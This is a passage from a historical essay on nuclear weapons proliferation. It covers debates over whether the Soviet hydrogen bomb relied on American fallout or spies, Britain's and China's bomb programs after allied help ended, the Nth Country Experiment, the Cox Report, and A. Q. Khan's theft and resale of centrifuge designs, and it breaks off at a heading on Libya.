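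A fusion explosion releases an enormous number of neutrons. If the fuel is highly compressed, the neutrons are packed more densely, and heavy atoms in the bomb absorb many of them in an instant, producing isotopes that do not occur in nature. Chemists who measure these isotopes in the debris can infer that something compressed the fuel far more than ordinary explosives could. The effect in Mike was so strong that American scientists found two new elements in the debris, einsteinium and fermium. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that a competent Soviet group might have concluded from the debris that the fuel had been compressed, which he called "the key to the whole business". He thought they would then have needed about three years to build a bomb.

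Others had worried about this before the test. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, urged the Secretary of State to postpone Mike. He had headed the panel that reviewed the dust from the first Soviet atomic test, and knew that analysts had used it to identify the type of bomb and learn something of how the Soviets had made it.

Debris analysis worked. When the Soviet Union tested the Layer Cake in August 1953, Bethe and three colleagues needed only a month to establish from the dust that the bomb used uranium and not plutonium, that fusion had contributed substantially, and that it was not a two-stage design. Bethe also said British scientists told him in 1960 that they got the idea of compression from dust the Americans had given them from the 1955 Soviet test. He was recalling a conversation from nearly thirty years earlier, but he had no obvious reason to invent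 it.

Hirsch and Mathews show only that the Soviet Union had an opportunity, and they say they do not know whether Soviet scientists used it. Much of the strength of their case comes from Bethe's view that the American discovery was a series of accidents, which would make it a remarkable coincidence if the Soviets had followed the same course on their own.

A Russian physics journal printed a translation of their article in 1991, hoping that Soviet weapon designers would respond. Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov (1996) did so in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb*, defending the design as the work of Soviet physicists. Because Khariton had been the scientific head of the weapons laboratory from 1946 to 1992, few people were better placed to know what it had received, though few had more reason to insist that its work was original.

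Soviet scientists tried to collect dust from Mike. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague, Viktor Davidenko, gathered boxes of fresh snow, hoping to find traces of the explosion. A chemist concentrated the sample and then absent-mindedly poured it down the drain.

What Soviet scientists did in the sixteen months after Mike is better evidence against the debris theory. Goncharov quotes a note of 2 December 1952 in which Beria, having heard of the American test, told the laboratory to make every effort to finish the Layer Cake. In November 1953 the government ordered a larger Layer Cake. The sketch by Zeldovich and Sakharov in January 1954 still used gas for compression. If Soviet chemists had learned from the debris how Mike worked, their physicists would hardly have spent more than a year on designs that ignored it. In any case, they already knew that compression mattered.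 Sakharov had suggested in January 1949 that an extra plutonium charge might compress the Layer Cake. He lacked a good way to use the energy of one explosion to compress the other unit evenly, and evidence of strong compression would not by itself have given him one.

News of a later American test seems to have helped more. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded Bravo, its most powerful bomb ever, and fallout made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill. In Goncharov's account, reports of the explosion helped Soviet scientists only by convincing them that an effective design existed. They had just given up the Tube and were finding that the Layer Cake could not grow much larger, so a two-stage bomb was the only possibility left. They hit on compression by radiation that March or April.

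No known document mentions a secret analysis of dust from Bravo, though the timing would also fit one, and Goncharov, as one of the bomb's designers, is not a neutral witness. Wellerstein and Geist find nothing in the declassified Soviet papers to suggest that the designers had any insight into the American weapons. Even after the Soviet designers had their own two-stage design, they were unsure whether American bombs worked the same way. Wellerstein and Geist add that the Russian security services would surely have claimed credit for the bomb if they could, because doing so would have discredited Sakharov, who became a prominent dissident.

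Wellerstein and Geist also respond to Bethe's point about coincidence. The January 1954 sketch shows a box with an atomic bomb at one end and what looks like a Layer Cake at the other. Designers who had struggled for years to compress a Layer Cake with ordinary explosives had a natural reason to try an atomic bomb instead. They could reach the two-stage design this way without repeating any American accident.

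In 2008 Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman blamed an unidentified spy at Los Alamos instead. Historians called their case sketchy but worth investigating, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008). Nobody has named the spy, and for their theory to hold, the spy must have delivered a secret that Zeldovich and Sakharov did not know in January 1954.

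### What the test dates show

| Date | Country | Device | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike: two-stage, about 80 tons, not a usable weapon | more than 10 megatons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Layer Cake, small enough for an aircraft to carry | 400 kilotons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo: two-stage, with solid fuel | 15 megatons |
| 6 November 1955 | Soviet Union | Layer Cake without tritium, dropped from an aircraft | less than in 1953 |
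| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | First Soviet two-stage bomb, dropped from an aircraft | 1.6 megatons |

A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand kilotons. The Soviet designers halved the power of their last test in the table to protect people living nearby.

The United States led the Soviet Union in two-stage bombs by three years and three weeks, about a year less than its lead in atomic bombs. That interval does not show whether the Soviets copied. Bethe thought it was consistent with a team learning the principle from fallout, but the team could equally well have discovered it independently in 1954.

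The order of the tests is more informative. The first Soviet thermonuclear bomb was a type that the United States had considered and set aside, so Soviet designers cannot have copied it from an American test. The time from idea to explosion also does not suggest outside help. The Americans took 20 months, from Ulam and Teller's report of March 1951 to the Mike test, and the Soviets took 19 or 20, from the spring of 1954 to November 1955.

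Which country was ahead also depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. Bethe called the Layer Cake a boosted fission weapon, and the Nuclear Museum reports his panel's finding that fusion supplied no more than 20 per cent of its energy. But Wellerstein and Geist note that the proportion was the same for Mike. The Soviet Union was nine months behind if the Layer Cake counts, but ahead if only thermonuclear bombs dropped from an aircraft count, since the United States first dropped one in May 1956.

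### The decision to go faster

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin a crash program for the Super. The General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against it. Its members thought that a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. But making tritium for the Super would reduce the production of plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs, and they believed that a weapon of unlimited power would be useful mainly for killing civilians in huge numbers.

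Six committee members also answered the argument for racing the Soviet Union. They wrote that the Soviets might well build the weapon, but that American work on it would not deter them. The six added that if the Soviets ever used it, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. In a separate statement, Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other nations to join it in a pledge not to build one.

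Truman rejected this advice on 31 January 1950. According to an official who recorded the meeting, Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. Hirsch and Mathews leave open whether Fuchs influenced this first directive. The British government announced his arrest a few days later.

The second directive, issued six weeks after the first, ordered an all-out program, and Fuchs's confession certainly influenced it. In February a Pentagon memorandum raised the possibility that the Soviets were already producing hydrogen bombs, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for all-out development. Teller later called it ironic that Fuchs, who had given away America's atomic secrets, had also influenced the decision to proceed.

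Those who drew this conclusion reasoned that Fuchs had known about the Super, so the Soviets knew about it too, and might be ahead because they had been working on it while Los Alamos was not. The inference has some merit, because a rival that has the leader's plans is closer behind than the leader thought. Fuchs was also in custody, so he could not pass on whatever the faster program discovered.

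But Fuchs could have told the Soviets only what Los Alamos knew in 1946. That could help them catch up to where the Americans had been that year, but they could get ahead only through their own work. The leak was therefore only as useful as the plans, and American officials had not checked whether the plans would work. Bethe and Richard Garwin, who designed one of the measurements that counted against the Super, both later said that scientists could have done the decisive work before Truman decided. If they had, the government would have known in January 1950 that the design Fuchs had given away would not work.

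The reasoning also left out how Moscow would respond. The Soviet government had ordered only a feasibility study in 1948. Its scientists had recommendations for a larger program ready by mid-1949, but Goncharov finds that the leaders held off until Truman's announcement. Beria's committee was discussing the hydrogen bomb within four days of the announcement, and on 26 February the government ordered scientists to build one. Truman's second directive thus responded to a Soviet program that had only just moved from studying a bomb to building one, partly because of his first directive.

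The Soviet leaders might have given that order anyway, since they had Sakharov's promising idea and had never turned down a more powerful weapon. Truman's announcement therefore probably affected when the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb more than whether it did, and so did the American tests. Davidenko was already urging his colleagues to think about two-stage bombs in 1952, before Mike, so they might have worked out the design without Bravo, though perhaps a year or more later. The physicist Herbert York, a former head of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, thought it "very probable" that the Soviet hydrogen bomb would have come "very much later" if the United States had not tested one. He based this partly on what fallout could have revealed, which now looks like the weakest part of his case, but the effect of news of the tests supports his view.

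Following the committee's advice would have been less risky than Truman feared. On 16 November 1952, two weeks after Mike, the United States tested a pure fission bomb with a yield of several hundred kilotons, so it could have matched the Soviet Layer Cake of 1953 without a hydrogen bomb. The United States would have been at a real disadvantage only if the Soviets had found the two-stage design first and it had then been slow to follow.

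Bush saw one last chance to stop before the Mike test, and wanted the United States to propose an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would test a hydrogen bomb. Each country would detect any violation by the other at once, so the agreement would need no separate policing. A ban might have stopped both countries before either had shown that the two-stage principle worked, and neither would have relied on an untested design as readily as on a proven one. The Soviets might have refused because they were then preparing the Layer Cake for a test in 1953, but the United States went ahead with Mike without asking them.

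## Britain and China after their partners stopped helping

Britain exploded its first atomic bomb on 3 October 1952, four weeks before the Mike test, in the hull of an old frigate anchored off north-western Australia. China exploded its first on 16 October 1964 in the Xinjiang desert. Each country had learned much of what it knew from an ally, openly and by agreement, but the ally had stopped helping years before the test.

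### Britain after the McMahon Act

For a while Britain was the leader. Its MAUD report of July 1941, which Kurchatov later read in Moscow, convinced American officials that a bomb could be ready in time for use in the war. But Britain could not spare the money and labour for huge plants, which would also have been within range of German bombers, and in August 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed that their countries would work on the bomb together. About twenty scientists went from Britain to Los Alamos. Rudolf Peierls led a group of theorists working on implosion, and James Tuck helped devise the explosive charges that compressed the core evenly. The mathematician William Penney studied blast effects and watched the bombing of Nagasaki from an observation plane.

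These scientists came home with a good knowledge of the bomb but knew much less about making plutonium, because General Groves had kept the British out of the reactors and chemical plants at Hanford in Washington State.

Britain expected the partnership to last. In the September 1944 memorandum in which they agreed to have Bohr watched, Churchill and Roosevelt promised full cooperation after the war. Few others knew of this promise. After Roosevelt died, American officials could not find their copy of the memorandum, and Congress was unaware of the promise when it passed the McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act forbade Americans to give any foreign country secret information about atomic weapons or the production of fissile material, with no exception for Britain.

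In January 1947 six British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb, even though the McMahon Act had cut off new information from the United States. Penney took charge of the design. That summer he wrote out what he remembered of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos and divided the work on its parts among his staff.

Most of what the British had to work out again concerned plutonium. Engineers designed their own reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, and cooled them with air, whereas the Americans had used river water. Chemists had only milligrams of plutonium to practise on when they developed a way to extract it from the fuel. The first Windscale reactor started in October 1950, and the first piece of plutonium metal followed in March 1952. Penney's team tested the bomb six months later, with some Canadian plutonium in its core.

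Klaus Fuchs helped with the British bomb too. He was head of theoretical physics at Harwell, and he also advised Penney's designers because few people in Britain knew as much about implosion. They lost his advice when he was arrested in 1950. The arrest also ended talks in which American officials had been considering a fuller exchange of information with Britain.

Britain was slower than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, even though it had the people who had done the work and the Soviets had mainly their documents. The British took about 62 months to get from their first chain reaction, in a small reactor at Harwell in August 1947, to their first explosion. The Soviets had taken 32. The difference came from resources rather than skill. The Soviet state put hundreds of thousands of people to work on its bomb, while the British government was short of money, steel and engineers and had a country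 to rebuild.

Britain tested its own two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1957. Congress relaxed the McMahon Act the following year, and British designers regained access to American designs and built versions of them. The act had delayed Britain's program and made it repeat a good deal of work, but Britain, the main country denied information during those twelve years, already had the most important part of it.

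### What Moscow gave China

China started with far less than Britain. In January 1955, when the Chinese leadership decided to seek a bomb, Premier Zhou Enlai told his government that China had no prior foundation in atomic energy. He asked the minister of higher education whether he understood the subject. The minister said no, and Zhou told him to sit in on some courses.

*Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) uses Chinese and Russian archives to trace six nuclear agreements that China and the Soviet Union signed between 1954 and 1958. The early ones covered uranium mining and peaceful research. The two countries signed the weapons agreement on 15 October 1957, a few months after colleagues of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried and failed to remove him. Mao had promptly supported Khrushchev, and Shen and Xia conclude that Khrushchev gave him nuclear technology in return.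 Moscow agreed to supply a model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and uranium hexafluoride gas to start the enrichment plant.

Soviet specialists helped China build a research reactor and a cyclotron near Beijing, chose sites for plants, designed the plants and trained people to run them. A former Chinese vice-minister recalled more than 1,000 Soviet specialists in the nuclear ministry, though Russian sources give 640. A former head of the Institute of Physics in Beijing said that the number of nuclear physicists there grew from about 60 to 6,000 in two and a half years, but the larger figure must include technicians and other staff. Several of China's best physicists also worked at Dubna, an international institute near Moscow, where they could discuss current research freely.

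Soviet leaders were less generous with help on the bomb itself. In June 1958, according to the Nuclear Museum, the weapon designer Evgeny Negin led a delegation to Beijing to explain how to make a nuclear weapon. Each lecturer could discuss only the part of a 1951 Soviet bomb that he was responsible for, and Moscow rejected a proposal to share a newer design. The 1951 bomb was probably the improved successor to the Soviet copy of the American design. Some Soviet advisers in China had no instructions about what was secret, so they kept quiet for fear of punishment or told the Chinese things that had already been in the newspapers.

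### The sample bomb that never came

The bomb model was ready to ship, but by one Russian account it sat for about half a year in sealed railway cars under guard, while Soviet officials told the Chinese first that they needed a special storeroom and then that it was not secure enough. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership approved a letter saying that it would hold back the model and the technical data for the time being, because the delivery could wreck the Geneva talks on banning nuclear tests if Western governments found out about it. The letter added that China would not need the data for at least two years, because it had no fissile material yet.

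Historians disagree about Khrushchev's real reason for ending the aid. Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, a review of recent books on the Chinese arsenal, attributes the decision to alarm at Mao's willingness to contemplate a nuclear war that killed half of mankind. But Mao had expressed that willingness in Moscow in November 1957, and Shen and Xia point out that aid flowed smoothly for most of a year afterwards. They think the turning point came in the summer of 1958, when China, without consulting Moscow, shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan's government, and the Soviet Union ended up offering nuclear protection in a crisis it had not expected.

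A quarrel over an American Sidewinder missile further strained relations between China and the Soviet Union. A Taiwanese aircraft had fired the missile, and it had landed in China without exploding. Soviet engineers asked to study it, but the Chinese put them off for months and finally handed it over without the sensor that guided it to its target. Khrushchev, who was supplying China with nuclear technology, resented having to beg for a captured missile.

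Shen and Xia's explanation fits the dates better, but Mao's remarks probably made the shelling look more dangerous. In either case, Khrushchev had helped a friendly government and then begun to doubt that it would stay friendly. By 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border, and Mao was telling his army to prepare for nuclear war.

By 23 August 1960 the last Soviet specialists had left China's nuclear industry. They took important blueprints with them, though some quietly left documents behind for their Chinese colleagues. Of 30 nuclear projects the Soviet Union had promised to help build, nine were complete and nine others had to shut down for lack of equipment and materials.

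### How China finished the work

The uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, in north-western China, mattered most for the first bomb, but China almost did without it. The physicist Hui Zhang (2017) writes in *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* that the Chinese negotiators who went to Moscow in 1956 had planned to use plutonium because enrichment was so expensive. They changed their minds during the talks, and the surprised Soviet side offered them second-hand diffusion equipment that it had just retired.

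When Moscow withheld the bomb model in 1959, the Chinese ministry rushed construction at Lanzhou so that its staff could learn from the Soviet experts while they were still there. Workers installed the first machines on 27 December, eight months before the experts left. The ministry then suspended work on its plutonium reactor, which had hardly begun, and concentrated on Lanzhou. It finished assembling the machines in November 1962.

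The plant also needed uranium hexafluoride, and in June 1960 Moscow had refused to explain how to make it. Chinese chemists built a small facility near Beijing around two simple stoves, each two metres high, and by October 1963 they had made 18.5 tons of the compound. The Lanzhou plant produced its first weapon-grade uranium on 14 January 1964, and a workshop made the first bomb core that May.

Meanwhile, a small group of theorists under Deng Jiaxian, who had taken his doctorate in the United States, worked out the design. They had incomplete notes from a Soviet lecture, but the notes' figure for the pressure inside the bomb did not match their own calculations. They repeated the calculations nine times before they were satisfied that the figure was wrong. Deng submitted a preliminary design in March 1963, ten months before China had any uranium for it.

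The missing model therefore delayed China little, as the Soviets had predicted in their letter. Losing the specialists and their equipment probably caused a longer delay, since it affected the plant that everyone was waiting for. Even so, China tested its bomb five years and four months after the refusal, although Zhou had planned for eight years. The project's code name, 596, stood for June 1959, to remind those working on it of the Soviet refusal.

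According to China's official history, Soviet help was so incomplete that Chinese scientists had to build the bomb by their own efforts. Ichikawa (2019) re-examines this view in *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"*. Some Soviet participants, by contrast, claimed to have saved China 15 years. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* sides with the official history because China was still on track for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviets had left. That conclusion does not follow, since China was on track partly because the Soviets had already supplied equipment, plans and training. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six agreements. This seems right, but nobody has convincingly estimated when China would have tested one without them.

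The Chinese hydrogen bomb owed less to foreign help, and its history resembles that of the Soviet one. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) describes how a group under Peng Huanwu began in 1963 with the Soviet Layer Cake design. How the group obtained it is still unknown, and some of its data were missing. After about a year, Peng concluded that the design could not lead to a true hydrogen bomb.

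The designers then looked for clues in print. With special permission, they borrowed and read every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from the Beijing library. They found one relevant sentence, which credited the hydrogen bomb to a brilliant idea of Edward Teller's without describing it. Zhou Guangzhao, who had worked at Dubna, learned more from magazine photographs. He noticed that many nuclear missiles were long cylinders, while a Layer Cake would be a large ball, and he inferred that a hydrogen bomb must work on a different principle. China tested a first device on 28 December 1966, 26 months after its first atomic bomb, and a full-scale hydrogen bomb the next June. None of the other first five nuclear powers had moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb so fast.

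### Could three physicists design a bomb?

In May 1964, a few months before the Chinese test, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, began to study how hard it was to design a nuclear bomb from scratch. It hired young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience and asked them to design one using only public sources. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, because the question was which country would be next to get the bomb. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* quotes the aim, a weapon that would "give a small nation a significant effect on their foreign relations".

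The three participants, David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden, spent about three working years on it between them. They chose implosion, the harder of the two basic methods. They had computers and some technical support, but could not carry out tests with explosives. When they needed an experiment, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's weapon experts told them what the result would have been.

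The experiment ended in April 1967. Lawrence Radiation Laboratory's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967) reached the public only decades later, with much of it blacked out. According to the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Nth Country Experiment*, the laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. The report's editor, an experienced weapon designer, told Dobson and Selden that their bomb was comparable to the one dropped on Hiroshima.

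This is good evidence that secrecy about the basic design no longer gave much protection by the 1960s, but weaker evidence about a real program. The physicists did not have to produce or machine fissile material, or find out why an explosive charge had fired unevenly. People who had done the real experiments supplied the answers to the imaginary ones, so the physicists never had to deal with a wrong measurement, as Deng's group did with the Soviet figure. Experts judged the result on paper. The physicists also knew that implosion worked, which nobody at Los Alamos had known in 1943.

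The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi think that designing and building a bomb depends heavily on tacit knowledge. They define its opposite, explicit knowledge, as information "that can be formulated in words or symbols" and therefore stored and copied, as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. In The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

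MacKenzie and Spinardi also observe that later countries generally took longer to build a bomb than the Americans, even though they knew it was possible and some had detailed information about how to do it. If explicit knowledge were enough, the later countries should have been quicker. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore conclude that if designers everywhere stopped designing and testing, their skills would be lost when they died, and nuclear weapons would become partly uninvented.

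The slowness of later programs doesn't prove much about tacit knowledge, because the countries differed so greatly in wealth and effort. Britain took longer than the Soviet Union, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and Soviet scientists had not. The time between obtaining bomb material and testing a bomb is more revealing. The Soviet Union tested its bomb about four months after it had weapon-grade plutonium, Britain about six months after its first plutonium metal, and China nine months after its first weapon-grade uranium. The Soviet Union had stolen the design, Britain remembered it, and China had worked most of it out, but in all three countries the designers were nearly ready when the material arrived.

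The Nth Country Experiment's conclusion about design is probably right, and MacKenzie and Spinardi are right about much of the other work of building a bomb. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives what he calls an incomplete list of what a bomb program needs, including chemists, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions able to manage a huge construction project. Soviet specialists gave China these things between 1955 and 1960. When a leader trains a follower's engineers, it gives away something more valuable than its blueprints.

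### The Cox Report

Thirty-five years after the Chinese test, a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China of relying on American secrets. Congress had set up the committee in June 1998, under the Republican Christopher Cox, to look into satellite launches on Chinese rockets. The committee extended its inquiry to the nuclear weapons laboratories that October and finished its secret report on 3 January 1999, so it spent less than three months on the nuclear part. The House Select Committee's *Cox Report, 1999* (1999) records that all nine members, five Republicans and four Democrats, approved it. A censored version appeared on 25 May.

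Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Nuclear Spying Allegations* (1999) summarizes the report's overview, which asserted that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. The most important was the W-88, a small and powerful warhead for submarine missiles. The committee said the thefts had given China design information on a par with America's own. Part of the evidence was a Chinese document about the W-88 that a man had brought to the CIA in 1995. The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent him, and nobody has convincingly explained why it would have done so.

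American intelligence agencies had made their own assessment that April, and its key findings appear in the Arms Control Association's *The Cox Report*. The agencies agreed that China had obtained secret information by spying, including at least basic facts about the W-88, and that this had probably sped up its work. But they did not know whether China had any blueprints. They thought it more likely that Chinese designers had used the information to guide their own program than to copy American warheads, and they could not tell how much spying had contributed compared with published papers, conferences and China's own research. China had not yet deployed any new warhead as a result of the spying.

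Scientists and China specialists at Stanford University were more critical. In *The Cox Committee Report*, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) found factual errors and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who examined the alleged warhead thefts, did not think the public report supported such a sweeping claim. In a separate article, he complained that the committee had counted the losses from scientific contact with China but not the gains to the United States. According to Physics Today (1999), the report and the newspapers both tended to exaggerate China's nuclear capability.

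The committee's critics had not seen its secret evidence, so they could not show that the committee was wrong. But the intelligence agencies also had access to such evidence, and their narrower conclusion is more believable. By the 1990s China had been designing thermonuclear weapons for three decades. A program with that much experience could learn a lot from a warhead's dimensions alone, as Zhou Guangzhao had from photographs, but it would still have to design and test its own warhead.

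The criminal case against Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist whom investigators suspected, did not settle the matter. The government never charged him with passing secrets to China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty in September 2000 to one count of mishandling secret data. The judge apologised for how the government had treated him.

China's work on the neutron bomb, a small thermonuclear weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation, gives a rough idea of how much stolen design information helps. According to the Cox committee, China took design information on the American version, the W-70, from Livermore in the late 1970s. Zhao, drawing on Hui Zhang's 2025 history of the Chinese program, dates China's success with its own neutron bomb to 1988. If the committee was right, Chinese designers still needed about ten years after the theft to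 produce a working weapon, which China's leaders then decided not to deploy.

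## Pakistan's stolen centrifuge designs and their resale

Soviet spies are best known for stealing the design of the bomb, but Soviet workers still had to learn mostly for themselves how to make plutonium. Pakistan's spying helped it make fissile material, the slower part of the work. In December 1975 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist at a Dutch engineering firm, went home with copied drawings of gas centrifuges. Pakistan used the technology to enrich uranium for its bombs, and Khan later sold it to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

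A gas centrifuge is a tube that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Engineers therefore link many centrifuges in a chain called a cascade. A centrifuge plant uses far less electricity than a gaseous diffusion plant and is much easier to hide. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who writes that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that made enough uranium for a bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, and by 2014 it might have cost as little as 20 million dollars.

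### The centrifuge's route through the Soviet Union

American scientists had the centrifuge first but abandoned it. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia separated uranium isotopes with one in 1941, when the American project was putting almost four times as much money into centrifuges as into gaseous diffusion. But Beams could not make the machines run well enough, and the Manhattan Project dropped them in 1944.

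Prisoners in the Soviet Union solved the problem. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, Manfred von Ardenne, who was working on enrichment for Beria, got the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe out of a detention camp in 1946. Zippe joined Max Steenbeck's group at von Ardenne's institute on the Black Sea, and by the early 1950s they had a reliable centrifuge. In *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), Wellerstein summarizes Kemp's finding that they needed only a few changes, mostly based on fifty-year-old engineering. Kemp concludes that the Manhattan Project could have had a working centrifuge but never developed its first design far enough.

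The Soviet Union released Zippe from imprisonment in 1956, and he went to work for a West German company. At a conference the next year, he realised how far ahead his Soviet group had been. In 1958 he went to Virginia to show Beams's laboratory how to build the group's centrifuge, and the American government let him write up the work in unclassified reports with diagrams and photographs.

In 1960 American officials recognised that centrifuges could help other countries get the bomb, and they tried to make the technology secret again. But Europeans had made the main advances and could continue their work outside the United States. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands did not want to depend on the United States for reactor fuel, so in 1970 they agreed to develop centrifuges together. The following year they founded the company Urenco to enrich uranium for power stations. Urenco, the leader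 whose work helped Pakistan get the bomb, had a purely civilian program.

### What Khan had access to

Khan had studied in West Berlin, the Netherlands and Belgium. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a firm that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005) reports that Khan was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week. He had no official clearance but returned many times with his employers' consent. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* describes a relaxed place with a snack shop in the centrifuge building. Khan was well liked, and workers there often saw him walking about with a notebook.

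In late 1974 the plant asked Khan to translate documents about two more advanced German centrifuges. He spent 16 days on them without supervision. His employers also let him take papers home, where his wife helped translate them. According to a veteran of the program quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, Khan saw so much because the Dutch were in a hurry to set up the German machine.

*Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, blames a misunderstanding about Khan's clearance. All three Urenco countries were supposed to approve any foreigner working on the project, but a Dutch security officer did not tell their joint commission about Khan, and later had to retire. Officials also assumed that anyone with a security clearance could safely see centrifuge designs. The vetting was not designed to identify people who might take such designs to another country,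 and in the mid-1970s few officials thought Pakistan might want them.

It is uncertain whether Khan arrived as a spy. The British file contains no sign that he did, and no grounds for believing that he collected information for Pakistan before 1975. But Laufer reports that Dutch intelligence began watching him soon after he started, because he asked about technical matters outside his own work. In his book on the network, David Albright describes Pakistan's defeat by India in 1971 as an identity crisis for Khan.

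India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Krepon (2012) says in *The Battle of the Khans* that Pakistan then assigned him to collect useful plans for making centrifuges. Khan had therefore already volunteered by the time he started work on the German documents. He later denied passing on the papers he took home, but he had also asked colleagues to photograph drawings for him and had offered some of them trips to Pakistan.

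Khan's employers moved him off enrichment work in October 1975, and on 15 December he left for Pakistan. In January 2005 the Dutch radio program Argos reported the contents of an investigation that the government had kept from parliament since 1979. According to the announcement on kernenergieinnederland.nl (2005), the investigators had concluded that he was able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge FDO possessed. For decades, the usual view had been that he stole outdated designs.

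In 1983, a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of espionage and sentenced him to four years in prison. He won an appeal in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. Laufer reports that Dutch authorities had two earlier chances to arrest him, but American intelligence officers persuaded them to leave him free so that they could watch him.

### The list of suppliers

Khan also took contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. The list may have been as valuable as the drawings, because a country without precision industry can't make the parts they specify. With the list, Pakistan could order parts from companies that already made them for Urenco.

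Pakistan began buying before Khan left. In August 1975 a physicist at its embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company about electrical equipment for controlling centrifuge motors. Pakistan also bought special steel tubes from another Dutch company, whose factory Khan visited. The British file gives the number of tubes as 6,200, while a Dutch report to parliament, cited in the U.S. Embassy in The Hague's *The Khan Affair* (1980), gives 6,500. Khan could still travel to the Netherlands then because nobody there grasped how serious his actions were until 1979. He also wrote to his old colleagues from Pakistan, sometimes through other people, to ask for more technical information.

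Western governments eventually tightened their export controls, and Khan's buyers adapted. A post in Arms Control Wonk's *The A.Q. Khan network* describes how his laboratory hid orders for forbidden parts in larger orders for things it did not need.

### How long Pakistan still needed

A. Q. Khan first worked under Munir Ahmad Khan, the head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission and no relation, but the two men quarrelled. In July 1976 Bhutto gave A. Q. Khan his own laboratory. The laboratory had working prototypes in 1978 and first enriched uranium on 4 April that year, less than 28 months after he had left the Netherlands. But Pakistan did not produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon until the mid-1980s. It first tested a weapon in May 1998, about two weeks after India had tested five.

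Pakistan enriched a little uranium in just over two years but took about ten to produce enough for a bomb. During those later years it had to build thousands of machines and keep them running together, and the stolen drawings could help much less with that.

Pakistan's atomic energy commission was also working on plutonium, but the United States was pressing other countries not to help with the plant that would extract it. That pressure may have made enrichment Pakistan's main hope for getting fissile material, which would have made Khan's theft more valuable to Pakistan.

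American officials cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 after learning of its enrichment plant. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of that year, and after that the United States needed Pakistan's cooperation more than it wanted to stop the Pakistani bomb.

### Iran

In the mid-1980s Khan began ordering about twice as many components as Pakistan needed. His laboratory was also moving to a newer type of centrifuge, which left him with old parts to sell. Western intelligence services were monitoring his purchases and did not notice that he had begun selling.

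Iran had tried to obtain nuclear technology openly from several countries, with little success, and decided to buy enrichment technology on the black market. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, later reconstructed the dealings from documents and interviews. According to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007), Iran said the network had delivered drawings and some components of two dismantled centrifuges in 1987. Iran assigned three researchers to the project for the next six years, and they did not ask the network for help with technical problems.

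Between 1994 and 1996, the network sold Iran more parts, most of which Libya had originally ordered. The parts were of poor quality, so at a meeting in Dubai in 1996 the sellers gave Iran a full set of drawings for the newer centrifuge as compensation. Iran did not use the drawings until 2002, because it could not yet manufacture even the older type reliably. It did not successfully test the older machines until the end of the 1990s. By November 2007 it had installed almost 3,000 of them and was enriching uranium, though to a level far below what a bomb needs.

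### Libya

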